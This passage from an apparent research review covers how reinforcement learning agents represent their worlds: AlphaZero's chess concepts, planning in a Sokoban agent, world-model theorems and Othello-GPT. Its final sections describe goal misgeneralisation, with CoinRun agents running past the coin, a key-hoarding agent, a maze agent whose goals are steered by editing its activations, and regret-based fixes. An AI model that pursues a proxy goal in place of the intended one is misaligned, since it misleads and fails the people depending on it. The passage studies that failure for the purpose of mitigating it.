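Halvagal and colleagues attribute DQN's large loss in going from Space Invaders to Pong to a change of symmetry, since Space Invaders is symmetrical from left to right and Pong from top to bottom. But Breakout has the same symmetry as Space Invaders, and DQN's average rose slightly from Breakout to Pong. They acknowledge that they have found only a correlation between representation and transfer. A causal test would be to train PPO with an extra objective that makes it represent mirror images alike, and see whether it then transfers better.

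They also gave a text description of a small maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model released in 2024. The model represented positions with the same best move as similar, regardless of how the prompt described the maze. It clearly represented equivalent positions as similar when the prompt showed the maze as a tree, but not when the prompt listed the connections in random order. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the way a task is presented can also change which situations a network treats as alike.

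### What an actor and a critic each keep

PPO is an actor–critic method, so it learns values as well as a policy. In Halvagal and colleagues' network, the actor and critic shared all layers except the last, and the critic's values were less accurate than DQN's. The actor's objective seems to have influenced the shared layers more than the critic's did. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate networks to find out what each would represent on its own.

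They explain what to expect with an assembly line. An agent inspects parts one by one, accepts the good ones and rejects the defective ones. Accepting a defective part ends the task early. Suppose each correct decision earns 1 point, there is no discounting, and the agent makes no mistakes:

| Current part | Parts left, including this one | Value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 3 | Accept |
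| Defective | 3 | 3 | Reject |
| Good | 1 | 1 | Accept |

The actor can treat all good parts alike, however many parts are left, whereas the critic must represent how many are left but can ignore whether the current part is good. An agent with only the critic's most compact representation could not tell good parts from defective ones, so its best policy would be to reject every part to keep the task from ending early. A shared network with limited capacity may therefore be unable to represent everything that both the actor and the critic need.

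The researchers tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing the network's activity reduces uncertainty about something else. The table shows how this changed in PPO when the actor and critic no longer shared a representation:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
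| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor lost information about the level, and this loss can help it in levels it has never seen. An actor that recognises levels might learn that three parts on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangle. That rule would fail in a new level. The separated agents also did better than shared networks with four times as many weights, so network size alone does not explain the improvement.

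The actor's 37 per cent gain in information about value is surprising, since its objective does not require that information. Garcin and colleagues traced the gain to the experience the agent collected. The critic's estimates affect how the actor's policy changes, and therefore what the agent observes. With a separate critic, the agent's observations contained more information about value, while the share that the actor's network extracted did not change significantly.

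An objective can change a representation indirectly, by changing the learner's experience, so the input is harder to hold fixed in reinforcement learning than in a study of labelled pictures. Halvagal and colleagues' comparison avoids part of this problem by testing both networks on every position in the maze, but the networks may have visited those positions in different proportions during training.

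### Adding a prediction objective

A network can also have two objectives at once. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, trained agents to find a hidden reward in an eight-by-eight grid. An encoder compressed a picture of the grid into a few numbers (ten in the main experiment), and a second network estimated values from these numbers, much as DQN does. In some agents, a third network also had to predict the next step's numbers from the current numbers and the agent's action.

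An encoder trained only to predict the next step could do so perfectly by giving every square the same ten numbers, but those numbers would be useless. The researchers therefore added a term that pushes apart the representations of randomly chosen squares. They also trained agents with this term but without prediction, to see which of the two made the difference.

| Objective | How the encoder arranged the squares |
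|---|---|
| Value only | More space for squares near the reward |
| Value, and keeping squares apart | Evenly spaced, without regard to which squares were neighbours |
| Value, keeping squares apart, and prediction | Closer to the layout of the whole grid |

All three kinds of agent learned the task when their networks were large enough, but those that also predicted learned it in fewer steps and could learn it with fewer numbers in the encoder. When value was the only objective, more of the encoder's units stayed silent throughout the task, and its representations of different squares were less distinct.

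Some of what the predictive agents learn does not depend on where the reward is, much as a mouse learns about a corridor's images whether or not they bring water. To test whether this knowledge helped with another goal, Fang and Stachenfeld froze the encoder, moved the reward and let only the value network keep learning. Agents that had learned to predict several steps ahead adapted faster than those that had predicted only one. One-step prediction tended to preserve the relations between neighbouring squares but distort the grid as a whole.

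A prediction objective is useful only to the extent that the world is predictable, and its advantage over value alone disappeared as the researchers made the results of the agent's moves more random.

### Do large networks become alike anyway?

These experiments used fairly small networks, and most of the agents learned only one task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks become more capable, their representations converge even if their objectives, data and designs differ. They argue that pictures and sentences both come from the same world, so a network that models either well enough will arrive at the same statistical model of that world. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

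Their main argument is that each task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell ripe fruit from unripe fruit can represent size in any way or not at all. If it also has to sort fruit by size, name each variety and predict which will rot first, far fewer representations will work. Networks that perform many tasks well should therefore have fewer ways to differ. This is compatible with Halvagal and colleagues' result, because a single maze task allows many different representations.

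Huh and colleagues measured similarity by nearest neighbours. For each picture, they found the k pictures that a network represents as most similar to it, and calculated what fraction of these were also among the k nearest in another network. If k is 10 and two networks share three neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another's. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

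One result from Huh and colleagues suggests that the objective still matters. Vision models trained to match pictures with text had representations especially similar to those of language models, but the similarity fell after further training to classify pictures. They also accept that different senses may limit convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Their vision models learned from labels, captions or the pictures themselves, so the comparison did not test whether learning from reward leads to the same representation.

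Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that greater width and depth can raise similarity scores between networks even when their representations are unrelated. For measures that compare whole arrangements of data, the similarity expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the width (the number of units in a layer) divided by the number of samples. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to get a high score by luck.

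To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's data so that, for example, its activity for a lemon was paired with the other network's activity for a bus. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. After this correction, the trend towards similar overall arrangements largely disappeared. The networks still matched on nearest neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were. For example, two networks might both place a lime closest to a lemon, but one might place them much closer together than the other.

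Gröger and colleagues conclude that what networks share is their local neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove the trend towards convergence, so whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question. It also points out that Huh and colleagues' evidence came from agreement on neighbours, which is much weaker than the agreement their hypothesis claims. It argues that the training procedure and the objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across independently trained networks.

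Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between models fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it. The paper attributes much of the remaining similarity to the models' shared design and the shared statistics of language. It measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which Gröger and colleagues found to be sensitive to network width, so the high score before training may be partly an artefact. But Lindsay and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that untrained networks were fairly similar to trained ones.

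The disagreement is partly about what counts as "the same representation". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that similarity measures give inconsistent results and that researchers disagree about what networks are supposed to converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to consider what a network does with its representation in a task. By that standard, DQN and PPO would differ even if their representations shared most neighbours, because they use them to produce different outputs.

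A fair test would repeat Halvagal and colleagues' comparison with much larger agents that learn many tasks. If Huh and colleagues are right, DQN's and PPO's representations should become more alike as the number of tasks grows. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this question as largely unexplored for networks that predict the results of actions.

### Can one representation serve every reward?

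If training on many tasks narrows the range of possible representations, one representation might be good enough for any reward. The successor representation from the previous section comes close, since an agent can learn it without reward and then use it with any reward. But it stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state, which depends on how the agent behaves, and the best behaviour depends on the reward.

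Forward-backward learning is designed to solve this problem by learning many policies in advance, without reward. The forward part represents where an action leads under each policy, and the backward part summarises each possible outcome. When given a reward function, the agent uses the backward part to compress it into a short list of d numbers that selects a policy.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that this is exact only if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. The two-by-two grid has four states and four moves, so it needs at least 16 numbers. A world with continuous positions and movements would need infinitely many.

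With fewer numbers, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Suppose a world has only two combinations of state and action, and the agent keeps just the average of their two rewards. The agent then can't distinguish rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 0 and 1, even though they call for opposite choices. Rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 average to zero, so the agent can't distinguish them from no reward at all. Multiplying both rewards by ten makes the error ten times larger, but the agent's estimate stays at zero.

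This result shows that some rewards will depend on distinctions that a compact representation has lost, though such a representation may still work for most rewards that people care about. A second difficulty is that in forward-backward learning the policies and the representation depend on each other, so both keep changing during training. In a test world with three states, the standard method had not settled on the right answer after 100,000 training steps.

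Zheng and colleagues removed this circularity by learning a representation for a single policy, the one that had collected the data. Given a reward, their method calculates the values of actions under that policy and uses them to choose better actions, but it improves the policy only once. In the three-state world, the method reached its own target almost exactly within 40,000 steps. It also scored higher on average than standard forward-backward learning in eight of ten sets of simulated control tasks, although many differences were small.

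Other methods did better than this method on tasks where the agent was rewarded only for reaching a particular goal and was given its exact state instead of images. On most of these tasks, the best methods explicitly learned the distance between a state and a goal. So even when agents learn without any reward, their representations can suit some later rewards better than others.

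## What AlphaZero and a Sokoban agent came to represent

An agent that learns without reward can still represent much of its world. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver and colleagues cite in support of their hypothesis about reward, raises the question of how much knowledge a very simple reward can produce. Its designers gave it the rules of chess and the result of each game (win, draw or loss), but no human games to study and no advice about strategy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it went from random play to superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours.

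### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of the game's result (v). Its weights start out random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

To choose a move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves with a high p or that have led to good positions so far. When the line reaches a position the search has not examined, the network estimates the result from there, and the program uses this estimate to update the score of every move on the line. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because they reflect positions several moves ahead.

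The program plays a move, searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends. It stores each position with its π and the final result. Training then moves p towards π and v towards the result. In this invented example, the search has changed the order of three moves:

| Move | p (network) | Simulations | π (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 200 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 560 | 0.70 |
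| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 |

Suppose the program plays B and loses. REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method from the first section, would make B less likely, since the return was −1. AlphaZero's training makes B more likely, because the target for p comes from the search and the lost game lowers only v.

In a preprint on what the chess network learned, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe a training run of a million steps. Each step used 4,096 positions from a store of the latest million, and after every 1,000 steps a newer network took over playing the games. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better targets to learn from.

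The result of a game carries at most 1.6 bits of information, while the search supplies probabilities for the moves in every position. The search computes these from the rules and from what the network has learned from earlier results, so it adds no outside information. Even some of the results depend on the network, because in 80 per cent of games a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5 per cent.

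AlphaZero had advantages besides reward, because its engineers built in a search algorithm and a perfect simulator of the game, which no animal has.

### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for familiar chess concepts inside the network. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions with a formula that includes terms for threats, king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

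For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They repeated this at every layer and at many points in the network's training. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For comparison, they ran the probes on the raw board and on the untrained network.

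| Concept | How well a probe could predict it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score | Poorly until about 16,000 steps; r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps on |
| Whether the opponent could give checkmate next move | Better with each stage of the network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Best in an early layer, then much worse in later layers of well-trained networks |
| Number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Poorly at every layer and stage of training |

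Many concepts appeared at around 32,000 training steps. After that, the probes' accuracy typically rose through about the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave similar results.

The checkmate result shows that, before any search, the network's activity contained information about what the opponent could do next. The result for threats suggests that the network computes some concepts as intermediate steps. Later layers may discard them or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

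Most of the concepts that the probes predicted badly involved pawns. This may be a weakness of the probes, because the researchers penalised them for using many units and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

When a probe predicted Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's network, its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a threat because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges of pieces before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the threatened queen into account. What the network represents therefore depends on the rest of the program as well as on the reward.

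These results are correlations, since McGrath and colleagues did not change the network's activity to see whether its moves changed. The network's knowledge was also specific to chess. The same design can learn Go, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

### Concepts missing from human games

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chess players did not yet have. For a given position, they took the line of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred and some lines that it rejected. They recorded the network's activity, z, after each move. They then looked for a set of weights, w, that used as few units as possible and satisfied

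w · z(preferred line) ≥ w · z(rejected line)

at each step. Such a w may correspond to something that the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. With the inequality reversed, it may correspond to something that the plan avoids.

The researchers kept only the concepts that passed two tests. First, examples of the concept had to help another network learn to play similar positions, while examples chosen with random weights did not help. Second, the concept had to contain information found in the activity of AlphaZero's network for its own games but not for grandmasters' games. "New" therefore means missing from AlphaZero's representation of a sample of human games, and some player may still have had the idea before.

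In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would capture with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen away to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters. The players first looked for the best moves in puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and the researchers tested them again. The players found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The sample was very small, and because the study compared the players with their own earlier performance, practice with unusual puzzles could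 explain part of the gain.

Still, the result suggests that reward and search together produced some useful knowledge that was missing from a large body of human play. A network trained only to predict grandmasters' moves would have had less chance to learn it.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

AlphaZero can plan because its engineers wrote a search procedure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in search and no model of its world. It learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

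The agent's network has three layers. Each layer is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and the network runs three rounds of computation before each move. After 250 million moves of training, the researchers looked for two kinds of information about each square:

- whether the agent would push a box off it later in the game, and in which direction
- whether the agent would step onto it later, and from which direction

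Neither answer is visible on the board, because both depend on what the agent does later. Yet linear probes that used only the 32 numbers for a square predicted the answers far better than probes that used the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

They also saw these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and saw some change when the first version would not have worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved with the extra computation. The agent also solved more puzzles with the extra time, and its ability to benefit from that time appeared in training along with the routes.

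To test whether the agent acted on these planned routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. A probe assigns a list of 32 weights to each possible answer, such as "never" or "left". The researchers added the weights for "never" to the agent's activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the direction that led along the long route to its activity at the start of that route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

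| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, probably because any large disturbance can push the agent off the short route. But the probes' weights did much better in every case, especially for boxes in the third layer. This is stronger evidence than McGrath and colleagues had for AlphaZero, because it shows that the information affects what the agent does many moves later.

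The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual examples of routes that changed. The network's design also helped, since it has a place for every square and computes repeatedly before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

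### When an agent must have a model of its world

The Sokoban agent learned to predict the consequences of its actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must also learn to do this. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

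The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see the current state completely and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probabilities never change and that there are at least two actions.

The agent has to accept goals made up of as many as n steps, including choices between goals, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how such an agent acts under different goals can then estimate every probability with an error of at most

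√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | Agent with half the best success rate (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on an unknown share of pushes. The robot succeeds if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than k times. A perfect agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. If it presses red when k is 6 and green when k is 7, the door must open on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. Using 100 pushes instead of ten narrows the range to about one percentage point.

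The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals all concern the very next moment. If pushing opens a door 70 per cent of the time and kicking opens it 20 per cent of the time, an agent whose goal is to open the door immediately will push. It would also push if the figures were 30 and 20 per cent, or 99 and 98, so its choice shows which action is better but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a world model. A single distant goal also gives an observer too few choices to reconstruct the whole model, so the theorem does not apply to an agent like AlphaZero that only tries to win. Such an agent may still have a model, as the Sokoban agent's plans suggest.

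In a test with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered more accurate models from agents that could handle longer goals. This worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem does not require an agent to learn about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01 and goals have 51 steps, the error can be as large as 0.02, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. The original proof applies only to agents that see the whole state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove this restriction.

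The proof does not involve reward, so it applies to any agent with the required abilities, whether the agent acquired them through reward, prediction or inheritance. The proof also concerns information in the agent's policy, not in its internal activity. Two agents with the same policy contain the same recoverable model, but they might store it differently or never use it to plan.

### Learning the Othello board without trying to win

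If the range of goals matters more than reward, a network might learn about a game without ever trying to win it. One test uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. The network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and it learned only to predict legal next moves (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). The players in its main training games chose legal moves at random, so they were not trying to win either.

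A list of moves does not directly give the colours on the board. Black's opening move to D3, for example, turns the white disc on D4 black, although D4 never appears in the list. The four central squares hold discs from the start, so no player ever moves there, and the network has to compute their colours entirely from moves on other squares.

Othello-GPT's activity encoded the state of the board, and changing this activity changed its predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

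A network can therefore learn the state of a game without reward. AlphaZero did not have to learn the state, because it receives the board as input. Training added information about consequences, such as which side is likely to win and whether checkmate is near. A network that predicts random legal moves does not need to represent which side would win with good play.

But AlphaZero's network also learns by predicting which move its search will choose and what the result of the game will be. Reward determines what counts as a good result, and therefore which moves the search chooses and which positions the network learns from.

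Training data can reflect a goal even when the network gets no reward. *Emergent World Representations* also compared two networks that had learned to predict moves, one from random games and the other from championship games, where the players were trying to win. It found dramatic differences between the two networks' representations.

Researchers could separate these influences by training three identical networks on Othello from lists of moves alone. The first would predict moves in random games, the second would learn to win by playing against itself, and the third would predict moves in the second network's games. If all three represented the board but only the second and third represented who was likely to win, the effect of reward would have come largely through the games it produced. If only the second represented who was likely to win, learning from the result itself would have produced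 that representation.

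## Agents that learned a different goal from the one rewarded

AlphaZero played the game it had trained on, so watching it play could hardly show whether it pursued anything other than winning. To find out what goal an agent has learned, researchers have to test it in a new situation where the rewarded goal and other possible goals require different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

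*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward comes from a coin at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using PPO, the policy-gradient method from the labyrinth experiment. During training, the coin gave a reward of 10 and always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

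The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that died or got stuck would have failed through a lack of skill instead.

A randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick it up without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

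Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels. When the coin was randomly placed in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often, and raising that percentage helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

### Why the reward could not separate the two goals

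In the following example, one policy goes to the coin and another runs to the end, and both are skilled enough to survive.

| Level | Position of the coin | Reward for going to the coin | Reward for running to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level with a pit | At the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training level with monsters | At the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training level with lava | At the end | 10 | 10 |
| Test level | On a ledge halfway | 10 | 0 |

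A policy-gradient update depends on the states the agent met, the actions it took and the return. In the three training levels, these would all be the same if the designer had meant to reward reaching the end, so every weight update would be the same too. More levels of this kind would not help, because the reward cannot favour either of two goals that earn the same reward in every training situation. Which goal the agent learns then depends on the network's inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning method to settle on one of several solutions that fit the training equally well.

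Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when that goal depends on simpler features than the intended one, or when the agent achieves it more often, much as evolved rewards can stand in for fitness. Another of their environments, Keys and Chests, shows the effect of frequency. An agent collects keys in a maze and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

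"Running to the end" might also be the wrong description of the CoinRun agent's goal, since the agent could have been heading for the end wall. In PPO, which is an actor–critic method, the critic estimates value. It gave high values to images of the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

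The actor and critic shared most of their network, yet the actor seems to have learned to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### A maze agent with two goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal workings of one of these agents. During training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and headed for the top right in others.

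The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, using three distances, such as the one between the cheese and the corner. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still mattered after the researchers accounted for path length. Seeing cheese nearby therefore seems to attract the agent, even when the walls make the path to it long.

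About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels in which the active spot followed the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

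The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single number in channel 55, out of 32,768 in that layer, to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right.

To measure the effect, they calculated how likely the agent was to take each step of the direct route to a chosen square, and averaged this over the route. Across all the squares of small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the real cheese raised the average further, so other parts of the network must also track it.

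They also recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese. Subtracting the difference from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They similarly found a pattern that made the agent more likely to go to the top right when they added it. Both edits worked at the same time, which suggests that the network represents the two goals at least partly separately.

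The agent misgeneralised even though it represented the cheese it was rewarded for finding. Channels in its network tracked the cheese all over the maze, although training had only required it to find cheese in one corner. A probe for the cheese's position would probably have succeeded even in mazes where the agent walked away from the cheese. Training had shaped both what the network represented and when that information controlled its movements, and the agent misgeneralised because of the second.

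### Which goal wins

If inductive bias determines which goal an agent learns, it would be useful to know the bias in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents with PPO to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

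Nothing in training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but the agents were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

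Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, and a feature the agent already valued slowed the learning of new ones. To explain this, Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, and the features the network learns fastest get most of the increase.

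In this invented example, training raises the goal's value to 4, and shape gets three times as much of any increase as colour.

| Training | Cross | Ring | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 3.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Black cross only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After training on the red cross, the agent values a black cross at 3 and a red ring at 1, so when it chooses one of the two, it chooses the cross 88 per cent of the time. If it then learns to reach black rings, it still values red crosses as highly as before. If it instead trains on black crosses next, it learns little about "black", because "cross" already supplies most of the value it needs.

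In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 adjustable numbers to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

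Langosco and colleagues instead found a preference for colour over shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both experiments used convolutional networks and PPO, so the bias must also depend on the particular shapes and colours. Brown and Young did find that influence varied among the shapes and among the colours, with the cross the most influential feature and black the least.

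### Training on the levels that separate the goals

Even when some training levels separate the goals, there may be too few of them to correct the agent. Suppose the coin lies away from the end in 1 per cent of levels, and an agent that runs to the end misses the coin in all of them. This agent still earns 99 per cent of the possible reward, and training may stop improving the agent before it learns to get the last 1 per cent.

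In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that fully pursues the wrong goal can still count as successfully trained. This can happen if the share of levels where the wrong goal earns less reward is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates. The theorem assumes nothing about inductive bias, so it shows only that this outcome is possible.

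Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the end has a regret of 0 in the ordinary levels and 10 in a level where it misses the coin. A second program searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them, so these rare levels soon make up much of its training. They prove that if the agent's highest regret over all mixes of levels is within a small amount ε of the minimum achievable, its average reward on any mix of those levels is within ε of the best possible.

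They tested this with a mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to seek the cheese only when about 10 per cent of levels had it elsewhere, whereas all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and ordinary training needed about 1 per cent of levels to have the cheese and dish apart. In the third, a version of keys and chests, ordinary training again needed about 10 per cent.

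The strongest method made small edits to high-regret levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It worked well in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. The exact calculation is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks, so a more practical version estimated the best possible reward as the highest the agent had earned in that level. In the keys-and-chests environment, the agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and regret looked small. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse there than ordinary training.

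All these methods require that someone can produce levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward itself?

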